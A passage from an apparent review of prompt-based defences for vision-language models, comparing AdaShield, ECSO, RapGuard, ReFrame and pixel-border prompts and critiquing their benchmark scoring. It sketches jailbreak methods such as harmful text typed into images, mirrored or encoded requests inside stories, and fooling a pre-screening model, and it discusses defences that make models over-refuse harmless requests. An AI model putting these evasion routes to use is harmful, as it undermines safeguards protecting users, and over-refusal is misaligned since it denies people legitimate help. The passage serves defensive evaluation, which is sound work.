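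6. **Store.** Save the prompt in the pool together with the request that produced it.

In one AdaShield example, on sexual content, a general prompt about illegal or unethical activity fails. The defender's stated reason for revising it is that the new prompt should contain more specific guidelines. The revised prompt tells the VLM to look for sexual content in the image, and the VLM then refuses.

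The defender's instructions include a general strategy of having the VLM check the picture, compare the request with the topic's rule, and apologise if the two conflict. The defender therefore mostly fits topic rules into a human-written template. This probably explains why the starting prompt hardly mattered when Wang, Liu and colleagues restarted the process from each of the five weaker prompts in the table above, with LLaVA as the VLM. The prompt with no named refusal had let through 62.09% of FigStep requests by itself. After refinement, it let through 11.62%, close to the 10.47% they got when they started from the full static prompt.

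The validation step seems very lenient. It accepts any prompt whose attack success rate on the validation requests is below a threshold, α, of 0.8. LLaVA with no defence has an attack success rate of 75.75% on the MM-SafetyBench test requests, so an empty prompt could well pass. AdaShield also reports that raising α made the final defence stronger, and presents this as evidence that validation is crucial. But a higher α lets more prompts through. Either α is really a minimum share of refusals, described the wrong way round, or the filter was making the defence worse.

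### Choosing a prompt for each request

When a new request arrives, AdaShield-Adaptive looks for the most similar request in the pool and uses the prompt stored with it. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that turns both text and images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that related items get similar lists. Wang, Liu and colleagues join the text embedding and the image embedding of each request into one list, z, and compare the lists by their cosine similarity:

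similarity = (z_new · z_stored) / (‖z_new‖ × ‖z_stored‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. If the highest similarity to any stored request is above a threshold β of 0.7, AdaShield adds that request's prompt. Otherwise it treats the new request as harmless and adds nothing.

They normalise the embeddings, and if this gives the text and image parts the same length, the formula reduces to the average of the text and image similarities. In the example below, the similarity values are made up, but the harmful request, its prompt and its response come from the paper's supplement.

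The harmful request has an image with a phrase at the bottom that names a financial activity, and text asking for guidance on that activity. Both benchmarks count financial advice as forbidden. A stored request about finance uses the same stock text, so the text similarity is 1. If the image similarity is 0.8, the average is 0.9, which is above the 0.7 threshold, so the system adds the stored prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is not a financial expert and must refuse all finance-related questions. LLaVA replies that it is sorry and cannot give financial advice, and refers the user to "scenario 11-Financial_Advice", a benchmark category label that the defender had copied into the prompt.

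The harmless request could be a photograph of a meal with a question about its ingredients. The closest stored request might have a text similarity of 0.5 and an image similarity of 0.4. The average is 0.45, so the system adds no prompt and LLaVA answers as it would without a defence.

FigStep's requests all use the same text about filling in an empty list, so a new FigStep request will have a text similarity of 1 to any stored one and needs an image similarity of only just over 0.4 to receive a stored defense prompt. Someone who used the same text with a harmless list, such as ways to save for a holiday, would probably get a prompt written for an attack, perhaps the one that forbids all talk of finance. A harmful request with new wording and an unfamiliar style of image could score below 0.7 and get no protection. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested neither case, since their harmful test requests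 came from the same two benchmarks as the pool.

Moving the threshold β only trades one error for the other. Raising it increased both the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench and the MM-Vet score, because the system added prompts to fewer harmful and harmless requests. In *GuardAlign*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of defences that detect unsafe images with CLIP and then add safety text, saying that the detection is inaccurate in complex scenes.

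### Results on attacks and ordinary questions

The next table has the main results, again scored by refusal phrases. "FigStep's prompt" is the earlier defensive prompt from FigStep's creators.

| Model | Defence | MM-SafetyBench, answered | FigStep, answered | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.75 | 70.47 | 36.8 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 69.50 | 64.88 | 33.1 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 77.96 | 73.72 | 36.3 |
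| | AdaShield-Static | 24.43 | 26.05 | 35.2 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 15.22 | 10.47 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 83.62 | 85.19 | 50.0 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 38.05 | 19.54 | 27.4 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 79.97 | 87.67 | 44.0 |
| | AdaShield-Static | 16.07 | 0.00 | 45.9 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 1.37 | 0.00 | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 65.75 | 95.71 | 14.8 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 5.08 | 0.00 | 0.9 |
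| | MLLM-Protector | 66.01 | 76.88 | 10.4 |
| | AdaShield-Static | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield-Adaptive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.9 |

The static prompt cut the number of FigStep requests LLaVA answered from 303 of 430 to 112, and the adaptive version cut it to 45. Both did far better than the earlier prompt. MLLM-Protector is a weak comparison because its harm detector failed on these attacks. Its accuracy with LLaVA was 4.34% on the pornography requests from MM-SafetyBench.

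These rates are not comparable with those for VLGuard. Zong and colleagues found that the same LLaVA model, with no defence, answered 92.90% of FigStep requests, compared with 70.47% here. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a broad phrase list that includes "avoid", "As an" and "Hello!", which probably explains much of the difference.

They also had a GPT model judge whether each response broke the topic's safety rule. The defences helped by this measure too, but LLaVA appeared less safe on FigStep than it did under the phrase search. The attack success rate was 87.21% with no defence, 35.58% with the static prompt and 22.33% with the adaptive version. The adaptive version therefore let through about 96 requests, compared with 45 under the phrase search.

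The judge rated only 3.33% of the undefended MiniGPT-v2's responses to FigStep unsafe, whereas the phrase search had counted 95.71% as successful attacks. Most of the responses must have contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. AdaShield's zeros for this model are therefore not much of an achievement, particularly as the static prompt also removed nearly all of the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

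The adaptive version restored MiniGPT-v2's score to 13.9 and kept the other two models within a point of their original scores. This is a good result for anyone whose users mostly ask everyday questions. The improvement probably comes from the threshold rather than better-worded prompts, because MM-Vet's questions look nothing like those in FigStep or MM-SafetyBench, so the system can answer them without adding a safety prompt. MM-Vet also contains no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about an ordinary pension, for example, would be a fairer test of prompts that tell the model to refuse anything financial.

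Matching the prompt to the request mattered less than having the pool. With a prompt chosen at random from the pool, LLaVA answered 18.20% of the MM-SafetyBench requests and 11.67% of the FigStep ones, compared with 15.22% and 10.47% with retrieval. CogVLM answered 4.56% of the MM-SafetyBench requests with a random prompt and 1.37% with retrieval. A random prompt gives most of the improvement over the static one, although Wang, Liu and colleagues call their retrieval method indispensable. On these benchmarks, a single refined prompt plus some rule for when to add it might do almost as well as retrieval.

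Recent papers still use AdaShield-Adaptive as a baseline, including *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety over several turns of conversation. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), an independent comparison, also found that both versions of AdaShield stopped most MM-SafetyBench attacks.

### The extra time per request

Wang, Liu and colleagues timed each defence with LLaVA on 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests.

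| Defence | Seconds per harmless request | Seconds per harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 9.40 |
| FigStep's prompt | 1.86 | 6.78 |
| MLLM-Protector | 2.88 | 16.03 |
| AdaShield-Static | 2.78 | 2.02 |
| AdaShield-Adaptive | 1.82 | 1.46 |

Responses to harmful requests became faster because an apology takes less time to generate than a page of instructions. For harmless requests, which make up most of the traffic on a normal service, the adaptive version added 0.06 seconds and the static prompt added about a second. A second seems like a lot for one extra paragraph of input, so the static prompt may also have made the answers longer.

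These times exclude building the pool, which takes repeated calls to the VLM, the defender and GPT-4 for about 200 training requests, plus further calls to validate every candidate prompt. Like fine-tuning, this is done once, but it does not require access to the VLM's weights. All three VLMs in the experiments were open models, despite the argument about commercial services.

### Where the prompts stop working

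Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AdaShield only for text-in-image attacks, and they leave images with optimised noise to future work. The static prompt's instruction to look for suspicious text or items would presumably do little against a photograph that looks normal to a person.

The pool also depends on which failures the researchers collected. To measure this effect, they split MM-SafetyBench into two groups of topics. The easier group covers plainly harmful activities such as fraud and malware, and the harder one covers topics such as legal opinions, health advice and political lobbying. The table shows the percentage of test requests LLaVA answered with pools built from different topics.

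| Pool built from | Easier topics, answered | Harder topics, answered | All topics, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier topics | 12.67 | 27.38 | 19.46 |
| Harder topics | 10.95 | 18.92 | 14.63 |
| All topics | 13.86 | 16.82 | 15.22 |

A pool built from the harder topics protected against the easier ones at least as well as the pools that had included those easier topics, but the pool built from easier topics let through 27.38% of the harder requests. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that AdaShield generalises to unseen topics, and that the quality of the training requests has a large effect. A team with time to collect only a few examples would do better to start with the borderline topics. However, the unseen topics still came in the benchmark's familiar format, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an attacker changes the format as well.

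Using a prompt pool built for another model gave mixed results. CogVLM did well with LLaVA's pool, answering 7.33% of MM-SafetyBench requests and 0.47% of FigStep ones. LLaVA gained almost nothing from CogVLM's pool, answering 22.26% and 25.43%, compared with 24.43% and 26.05% for the static prompt. One possible reason is that the static prompt already blocked every FigStep test request on CogVLM. The defender would then have had few failures to work on, and most of the FigStep prompts in that pool may be reworded copies of the static one. A service that replaces its model should probably rebuild the pool.

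The keyword search creates a different problem because it affects both which prompts enter the pool and how well they score. A response that opens with "I am sorry" and then gives the harmful steps would count as a refusal, and the prompt that produced it would move on to validation. A prompt would also move on if it led the model to advise the user to "avoid" getting caught. Such prompts may partly explain the gap between 10.47% and 22.33% for LLaVA on FigStep. Later audits found that keyword scoring makes serious errors with defensive prompts in general.

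The selection also never penalises over-refusal, because the validation requests all come from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and are all harmful. A prompt that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score, and only the similarity threshold protects harmless requests from such a prompt. Adding harmless requests to the validation set, preferably on the same topics as the harmful ones, would be an easy improvement.

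The stored prompts are also fixed once the pool is built, so they can reflect a topic but not the details of a particular image. This limitation motivates RapGuard and other defences that generate new text for each input.

### A safety prompt made of pixels

A defensive prompt can be visual instead of written. In *DAVSP*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add a border of trainable pixels around the user's picture. The border leaves the picture itself intact and gives training more room for adjustment than a faint pattern laid over it would.

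They train the border using the model's hidden states as well as its final answers, to make harmful requests easier for the model to recognise. This fits the account by Guo and colleagues, in which a VLM can still refuse but has trouble telling when it should. Unlike AdaShield, the method requires access to the model's internals during training. Afterwards, the border is part of the image and the model's weights are unchanged.

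Zhang and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) report that the border defends against harmful requests while preserving performance on harmless ones, and that removing either the border or the hidden-state training weakens the defence. They also report that a border trained on one model works on others. If that holds more widely, a team could train a border on an open model and use it with a closed one.

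## RapGuard, ECSO and ReFrame: defences written for each input

In *RapGuard*, Jiang, Tan and Yue (2024) raise two objections to fixed defensive prompts such as AdaShield's. The first is that one general guideline does not suit every scenario. In their example, a user sends a photograph of prescription bottles and asks about medication. The model still gives unsafe advice under a general safety prompt, but recommends a health professional when the prompt mentions medical risks.

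The second objection is that some harm arises only from the image and text together. The example given is a picture of alcoholic drinks with a request to teach a child to buy one. Neither the drinks nor teaching a child to shop is a problem alone, so a prompt that tells the model to look for suspicious items may not help.

AdaShield-Adaptive's topic rules partly address the first objection, but a prompt written in advance cannot include the details of a particular request, such as that the drink is alcoholic and the buyer is a child. RapGuard therefore has the model write a rationale about the request and builds a defensive prompt from it. It uses this prompt only when the model judges its own first answer to be harmful. ECSO, an earlier defence, also relies on this check.

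### ECSO: answering again without the picture

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) based ECSO (*Eyes Closed, Safety On*) on two observations. The first is a gap on VLSafe that Liu and colleagues also found: four of five VLMs gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time with the image, while all five came close to 100% without it. The second is that a VLM can often recognise harm in an answer it has just given.

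ECSO uses both observations, in up to four steps. Here F is the VLM, v is the image, x is the user's text, and each P is a fixed template:

1. **Answer as usual.** ỹ = F(v, x)
2. **Check the answer.** s = F(v, P_det(x, ỹ)). The template asks whether the response is harmful, unsafe and unethical, yes or no. If the model says no, the user receives ỹ and the process ends.
3. **Describe the image.** c = F(v, P_trans(x))
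4. **Answer again without the image.** y = F(no image, P_gen(c, x))

The third step includes the user's question so that the description covers what the question needs. For a question about the positions of two elephants, for instance, the description gave their positions, and the model could still answer correctly without the picture. A general caption left them out and led to a wrong answer.

By the fourth step, any harmful words in the picture have become ordinary text, and the base language model learned to refuse harmful text. The template also asks for a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" answer, so ECSO is partly a defensive prompt. On VLSafe, removing the image mattered less than Gou and colleagues suggest when they call it the key to safer answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate rose from about 20% to 91.8% with ECSO, and still reached 85.6% when they kept the image alongside the description.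 They report that keeping the image lowered the rate more on MM-SafetyBench, which makes sense because the harm there is in the image.

On MM-SafetyBench pictures with a harmful phrase typed underneath, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its eight categories average 48.8%, which also fits the gain it reports.) The eight categories exclude topics such as legal and health advice, where the benchmark expects a disclaimer. The models' harmless rates averaged under 15% on the excluded topics even with plain text, so there was little safe behaviour for ECSO to restore.

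Gou and colleagues also tested replacing the language model in ECSO's last step with the original from before image training. On VLSafe, the harmless rate rose from 81.6% to 89.0% for InternLM-XComposer-7B and from 91.8% to 93.3% for LLaVA. This suggests that image training erases some of the language model's safety, a modest effect that removing the image cannot undo. ECSO keeps the retrained language model because loading both would take more memory.

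### How well a model checks itself

ECSO cannot protect against a harmful answer that its second step misses. To test that step, Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked five VLMs to classify them. LLaVA classified 95.0% correctly, and the other four scored between 86.9% and 96.6%.

LLaVA judges harm more accurately when it can see the answer as well as the image and question. Its accuracy fell to 75.6% when it had to judge from the image and question alone. Gou and colleagues reason that harm is more explicit in a response than in a request, and this seems especially likely for text-in-image attacks.

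But the 1,000 responses are easy to classify. All the safe ones answer ordinary questions from LLaVA's training data, and all the unsafe ones answer harmful requests from benchmarks. The set contains no harmless answers about sensitive subjects, such as how to store medicines away from children, so 95.0% may overstate how well the check works on borderline responses.

The false alarm rates have the same limitation. On three benchmarks of ordinary questions, the five models flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their own answers. LLaVA flagged one of its 218 answers on MM-Vet. A false alarm also does less damage than it would with a stock refusal, because the user still gets an answer based on the description. When Gou and colleagues made LLaVA refuse flagged requests outright, its MM-Vet score was 30.0 instead of 30.6.

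ECSO can also generate training data. In one experiment, LLaVA was fine-tuned on 232 VLGuard requests that had drawn harmful answers, with ECSO's second answers replacing GPT-4V's refusals, plus some ordinary examples. The trained model's harmless rate on MM-SafetyBench was 81.4% without any defence at inference, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on 232 of VLGuard's own responses. Running ECSO on these models raised their rates to 90.1% and 89.2% respectively, above the 86.4% for ECSO alone. Fine-tuning and ECSO can therefore work better together than either does alone, at least when the fine-tuning set is this small.

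### RapGuard: turning a rationale into a prompt

RapGuard starts with the same two steps as ECSO but handles a flagged request differently. Writing x_i for the image and x_t for the text, the full sequence is:

1. **Raw answer.** y_raw = F(x_i, x_t)
2. **Self-check.** s_eval = F(x_i, P_eval(x_t, y_raw)). If the answer passes, the user receives y_raw.
3. **Rationale.** r = F(x_i, T(x_t)), where the template T asks the model to assess the risks of the image and text together.
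4. **Defensive prompt.** x_t′ = D(r) ⊕ x_t, where D turns the rationale into a prompt and ⊕ joins it to the user's text.
5. **Second answer.** y_final = F(x_i, x_t′)

In the example with the child, the rationale would be that the drink is alcoholic and that helping a child buy it is illegal. The final answer then discourages the plan. With a static prompt, the same model gave only a general reminder about supervision.

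RapGuard keeps the image in the last step, so the model can still use details that a description would miss. Any effect the image has on the model's refusals also remains, and RapGuard relies on the written warning to overcome it.

The fourth step only fills in a template, so it doesn't need a model call. A harmless request that passes the check takes two model calls and a flagged request takes four, the same as in ECSO. The RapGuard paper describes the rationale before the self-check, and if RapGuard wrote a rationale for every request, a harmless request would take three calls. The check generates very little text if the model only has to answer yes or no, but the user can't see any of the first answer until the check is finished.

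### RapGuard's results on harmful requests

Jiang, Tan and Yue compared the defences on three kinds of MM-SafetyBench image. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmless, and people checked its judgements. The table shows the average rate of harmless responses.

| Defence | Generated picture | Typed phrase | Picture with typed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| AdaShield | 95.3 | 89.1 | 85.9 |
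| ECSO | 95.1 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| RapGuard | 98.1 | 98.0 | 97.1 |

On the combined images, harmful responses fell from 48.6% with no defence to about 14% with AdaShield or ECSO and 2.9% with RapGuard. To reach 2.9%, RapGuard's self-check must have caught at least 94% of the harmful first answers. That is close to the accuracy Gou and colleagues measured for LLaVA, so the result is possible, but only if almost none of the second answers were harmful.

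Some of the figures behind these averages are hard to explain. In the eight categories that the two papers share, the rates for no defence and for ECSO exactly match Gou and colleagues' LLaVA results, so they are probably copied from that paper. AdaShield works quite differently from ECSO, yet its rate is within 0.4 points of ECSO's in all 27 combinations of category and image type.

Some of the rates also don't seem to match whole numbers of responses. Gou and colleagues' malware results all fit a set of 44 requests, where 37 harmless responses make 84.1%, 38 make 86.4% and 43 make 97.7%. For the same category, Jiang, Tan and Yue report 84.3% for AdaShield and 98.9% for RapGuard, and one pass over 44 requests cannot produce either number. Averaging over repeated runs might explain the mismatch. Until another team repeats the experiment, RapGuard's lead of 11 points seems too uncertain to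 base a choice on.

The benchmark also doesn't test the second objection. Most of the harm in it is already visible in the image, whereas the request about the child and the drink is dangerous only in combination. The only evidence that rationales help with such requests is a few sample responses. The first objection has better support, because RapGuard also beat a static prompt placed behind the same self-check.

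### Identical scores on ordinary questions

Jiang, Tan and Yue used MM-Vet to test whether RapGuard makes models over-defensive. The table gives each model's total score. The last row shows RapGuard without its self-check, so every question goes through the rationale and the defensive prompt.

| Defence | LLaVA-7B | CogVLM | MiniGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 50.0 | 14.8 |
| AdaShield | 36.0 | 49.4 | 14.5 |
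| ECSO | 35.6 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| RapGuard | 33.2 | 50.0 | 14.8 |
| RapGuard, no self-check | 29.0 | 45.0 | 12.0 |

RapGuard's scores on MM-Vet exactly match the undefended model's, both in total and on each of the six abilities the benchmark measures. RapGuard returns a raw answer unchanged if it passes the check, so the matching scores suggest that the check flagged few or none of the answers to these 218 questions.

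As with AdaShield, MM-Vet can't measure how often the defence would raise a false alarm over harmless questions that look dangerous. The last row gives a rough idea of how much a false alarm would reduce answer quality. Sending every question through the rationale and the defensive prompt lowered the scores by 2.8 to 5.0 points. The loss could well be larger on a question that resembles a harmful one.

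With AdaShield or ECSO, LLaVA scores higher than it does undefended, while the other two models score slightly lower. The ECSO figure is surprising because ECSO also returns the raw answer when the check passes. To gain 2.4 points on 218 questions, it would have to flag at least six and greatly improve the answers to them. In Gou and colleagues' own test, LLaVA flagged one question and its score moved from 30.5 to 30.6. Jiang, Tan and Yue may have used different settings for ECSO, or the scores may vary more between runs than the table shows.

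### When the rationale is wrong

RapGuard's defensive prompt can only be as good as the rationale it comes from, and in that rationale the model may misdescribe the picture or invent a danger. The harmless rate would hardly reveal such mistakes, because a response that declines a harmful request for the wrong reason is still safe. On a harmless request, though, the same mistake could lead the model to refuse or give a pointless warning.

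Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, measured how often rationales go wrong. They did not test RapGuard. They studied safety guards, models that label content as harmful or harmless and explain why, using four collections of memes. Their first measure covers what the rationale claims to see. A language model splits the rationale into small factual claims, and a verifier checks each one against the image:

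visual evidence score = supported claims / all visual claims

The second measure asks whether the rationale gives the right reason for the label, using only rationales whose visual claims were correct:

safety attribution score = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + misattribution) / 3

Over-flagging means finding harm in a harmless meme, and under-flagging means missing harm in a harmful one. Misattribution means correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target or the wrong kind of harm. The table shows how the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL performed when they reasoned in plain text before giving a label.

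| Memes about | Correct labels, 7B → 32B | Visual evidence, 7B → 32B | Safety attribution, 7B → 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 66.4 → 60.5 | 73.3 → 69.1 | 80.7 → 87.5 |
| US politics | 56.9 → 60.3 | 76.4 → 74.5 | 76.6 → 85.3 |
| Women (misogyny) | 71.4 → 69.3 | 81.4 → 80.6 | 75.9 → 89.4 |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | 60.2 → 62.5 | 75.7 → 73.8 | 72.7 → 80.5 |

Between 19% and 27% of the smaller model's visual claims had no support in the image, and the larger model did slightly worse on all four collections. The larger model was better at explaining why a meme was harmful, though Wang, Zhao and colleagues say little about this. More accurate labels did not reliably come with better visual evidence. Thyme, a method that trains the model to crop and inspect images, raised the 7B model's accuracy on COVID-19 memes from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the model's visual evidence score fell from 73.3 to 71.4.

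Claims about the properties of objects and the relations between them failed more often than claims about which objects were present. This is a problem for RapGuard, because whether a combination is dangerous depends on these details. A rationale has to identify the drink as alcoholic and connect it to the child.

The models were also more likely to see harm that wasn't there than to miss harm that was. This suggests that after a false alarm in the self-check, a rationale will often justify the mistake rather than correct it by finding no harm.

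Memes are an unusually hard test because much of their meaning depends on irony and political context. RapGuard's rationales may be more accurate on a photograph of pill bottles. But RapGuard's experiments used older and probably weaker models than Qwen2.5-VL, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, so there is little reason to assume these models' rationales were sound. Someone would need to check the rationales against the images, for both harmful and harmless requests.

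Wang, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the visual evidence. They rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for inspecting parts of an image only when this made its claims more accurate than those of a version without inspection tools. Visual evidence scores rose to between 94.5 and 97.8, but safety attribution improved by only 2.0 and 0.2 points on two of the four collections. The reward uses the same fact-checking procedure as the test, so some of the gain may be specific to that procedure. The training ran on eight GPUs, far more compute than a defence that only adds text needs.

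### ReFrame: rewriting the request before the main model sees it

ECSO and RapGuard let the model answer first and then look for harm. *ReFrame* (Jiang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines the request before the main model answers, using a small VLM that the service runs itself (Qwen3-VL-8B by default). The small model rewrites the request and passes the new version to the main model, which answers the user and can be a closed commercial model.

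The paper gives two reasons for rewriting. The first, utility dominance, is that a model concentrates on the task and overlooks the risk. In the paper's example, a user asks for a funny post about walking the wrong way on an escalator as a free treadmill, and the model writes it. When reminded to consider hidden risks, the model warns about falls and offers a safer joke, so it evidently had the knowledge to recognise the danger. The second reason, reasoning inertia, is that once a model starts following the steps and format of a disguised harmful request, each sentence it writes makes it more likely to continue. The paper illustrates both reasons with selected cases and does not measure how often either occurs.

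The small model, B, takes three calls to prepare a request with text q and image I:

1. **Risk card.** c_r = B(P_r; q, I). The card records whether the request needs a rewrite, what the user seems to want from the image and text together, what a response must avoid, and a plan for rewriting.
2. **Utility card.** c_u = B(P_u; q, I). This lists the parts of the request worth keeping, gives a neutral description of the image, and recommends whether to pass the image on.
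3. **Rewrite.** (q_s, g) = B(P_rr; q, I, c_r, c_u). The result is a new prompt, q_s, and a decision, g, on whether the main model receives the image.

If the risk card doesn't call for a rewrite, the new prompt keeps the user's words and may add a short note about the image. Otherwise, the small model writes a new instruction on a safe, related subject. For example, if the user asks for fishing techniques and the image shows a river with a no-fishing sign, the small model writes a request for advice on permits and places where fishing is legal.

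The risk card is effectively a rationale, so it can contain the same kinds of error. One of the paper's examples comes from MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The user wants ideas for decorating a child's study area, and the picture includes a grenade-shaped ornament. The risk card specifies a safety rewrite, and the main model receives a request for child-friendly decoration without the photograph. The user gets a useful answer instead of a refusal, but the main model can't suit its ideas to a room it hasn't seen. It also can't correct the description of the picture if the small model has misread it.

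### What ReFrame gains

GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, scored each response from 0 to 100 for safety and for utility (how helpful, relevant and complete it was). These are average ratings, so they can't be compared with harmless rates. The table gives safety first and utility second, with GPT-4.1 as the main model. The two MML sets hide the harmful words by mirroring or encoding them and wrap the request in a fictional story. SIUO pairs harmless-looking words and pictures that are dangerous together.

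| Benchmark | No defence | ECSO | ReFrame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 96.8 / 37.2 | 98.4 / 72.3 | 100.0 / 84.1 |
| MML, mirrored | 23.4 / 49.6 | 33.3 / 57.9 | 99.8 / 98.7 |
| MML, encoded | 22.3 / 46.9 | 37.2 / 51.5 | 99.7 / 97.0 |
| SIUO | 69.6 / 72.4 | 65.7 / 77.5 | 92.1 / 94.8 |
| MOSSBench | 99.5 / 84.0 | 98.8 / 88.7 | 99.9 / 95.9 |
| Average | 62.3 / 58.0 | 66.7 / 69.6 | 98.3 / 94.1 |

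The averages were similar with the other two commercial models, at 98.4 for safety and 95.4 for utility on Gemini-3-Flash, and 98.1 and 95.9 on Qwen3.5-Flash.

GPT-4.1 scores 96.8 for safety on MM-SafetyBench with no defence, so the benchmark used for most of ECSO's and RapGuard's results leaves little room to measure improvement in a model like this. The disguised requests are a harder test, and ReFrame did far better on them than ECSO. ECSO replaces the image but resends the user's original text in its last step, including the fictional story and formatting rules that ReFrame discards.

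SIUO comes closest to testing RapGuard's second objection. ReFrame's 22-point gain on SIUO is the best evidence among the three defences that a written analysis helps a model notice dangerous combinations, although SIUO has only 167 cases. When Jiang, Rong and colleagues removed the risk card, performance fell most on SIUO and the mirrored requests. Removing the utility card left most of the safety gain but made responses less useful, particularly on MOSSBench.

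A flat refusal of a harmful request gets a low utility score, but a polite redirection to a lawful subject can get a high one. So the 98.7 on mirrored requests means the judge rated the substitute answers highly, since a safe response can't have given the user what they asked for. On MOSSBench, a rise from 84.0 to 95.9 suggests fewer unhelpful responses, but the paper's main results don't include a refusal rate, and a long, friendly answer to a slightly different question might also score well.

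With ReFrame, GPT-4.1's average accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 37.3% to 46.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. Without ReFrame, GPT-4.1 got only 35.8% of these yes-or-no questions right, worse than guessing, so something was probably wrong with how it received or answered them. ReFrame raised this to 63.8%. On three sets of 60 university-level questions, it gained two correct answers in maths, two in physics and none in computer science. These results show no sign that ReFrame harms ordinary performance, but they are weak evidence that it helps. Jiang, Rong and colleagues also caution against reading them as a general gain in ability.

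ECSO's results in the same test look wrong. Its accuracy on the maths questions was 5%, down from 35% without a defence, so it must have turned at least 18 of GPT-4.1's 21 correct answers into wrong ones. ECSO only replaces an image after the self-check flags an answer, which happened on less than 5% of ordinary questions in Gou and colleagues' tests. Perhaps GPT-4.1 flagged its maths answers far more often, or Jiang, Rong and colleagues replaced every image. Either way, their comparison may understate what ECSO can do.

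### The extra cost

The three defences divide their costs differently. The table counts model calls, assuming that RapGuard writes a rationale only for flagged requests.

| Defence | Harmless request | Flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| ECSO | 2 main | 4 main |
| RapGuard | 2 main | 4 main |
| ReFrame | 3 small, 1 main | 3 small, 1 main |

ReFrame does the same work for every request, harmless or not, but it never adds a call to the main model. This matters to a team that pays a commercial provider for each call, though the team does need a GPU to run the small model.

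Jiang, Rong and colleagues report that ReFrame adds 0.84 seconds per request on one A100 GPU, compared with 1.50 seconds for ECSO and almost nothing for a fixed safety reminder. The reminder averaged 78.8 for safety on GPT-4.1, well above ECSO's 66.7, so it is a reasonable choice when delay matters most. ReFrame's delay may also be longer for a single user. An 8B model would normally take several seconds to write two cards and a new prompt for one request, so the 0.84-second figure probably comes from processing many requests at once.

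A smaller model can write the cards nearly as well. With cards from Qwen3-VL-4B, GPT-4.1 scored 99.7 for safety on the mirrored requests and 88.3 on SIUO. A newer, larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, did slightly worse on both (98.5 and 86.1), so a team would have to test the small model it plans to use.

Attackers can also target the small model. If they get it to write a harmless-looking risk card, the original request goes to the main model, and nothing checks the answer. The experiments use fixed, single-turn requests and assume that attackers can't see the cards. Jiang, Rong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who keeps adjusting a request to get past the defence might succeed more often.

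## How keyword scoring misread defensive prompts

Many results for defensive prompts depend on keyword scoring, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I am sorry". But a defensive prompt can change a model's wording without changing whether it answers. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Inference-Time Defense Methods for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found this problem in their own experiments. They first reported that combining defences made eight VLMs refuse 97% to 100% of harmless requests. In a revised version, they had a language model check the responses and estimated a refusal rate of 0.52% overall, and at most 3.24% for any one model and defence.

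### A safety preamble counted as a refusal

The tests covered four InternVL and four Qwen-VL models, with 4 to 38 billion parameters. One defence was a static safety prompt in the style of AdaShield. Another, in the style of RapGuard, had the model discuss whether the request was safe and answer it in the same response. The third ran the model on five noisy copies of the image and took a vote.

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a bicycle and asks what colour it is. With the rationale prompt, the model might write that the request is "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then say that the bicycle is red. The question is made up, but the quoted words come from a recorded response. The keyword search counts this complete answer as a refusal because it contains the word "harmful", even though the phrase begins with "not".

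Other ordinary phrases caused the same mistake. A model might write "I cannot determine" when a picture doesn't contain enough information, or repeat "I can't believe" from one of the answer options.

The revised analysis covers 500 harmless requests for each of eight models in seven configurations, which makes 28,000 responses.

| Responses to harmless requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 28,000 |
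| With a keyword flag | 7,532 |
| With a flag, but an answer according to the judge | 7,376 |
| Of those, from configurations with the rationale prompt | 6,648 |
| Refusals, as estimated with the judge | about 138 |

About 98% of the flags were therefore wrong, and the search found about 55 times as many refusals as the judge-based estimate. The estimate uses some 9,500 labels from the judge, covering nearly all the flagged responses and a sample of the rest. (The 0.52% is slightly more than 138 out of 28,000 because some responses did not qualify for the estimate.)

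Nine in ten of the errors came from configurations with the rationale prompt, and 96.2% of those errors matched the fixed wording that the prompt produces. This can't explain all of the first version's results, and the earlier run probably had some other fault. The first version also reported refusal rates of 99.2% to 100% for the noisy-image method alone, which would require nearly 4,000 flags. In the revised data, all the configurations without a rationale prompt produced at most 884 flags combined.

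Nutfullin and colleagues had checked their scorer before publishing the first version. They compared its labels with the full text of 200 random responses, 100 labelled safe and 100 labelled harmful, found no mistakes, and calculated that the error rate was unlikely to exceed 1.5%. Checking safe and harmful labels provides little evidence about whether the scorer can recognise a refusal of a harmless request, and the result is hard to reconcile with the errors they later found on harmful requests too.

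### Errors on harmful requests

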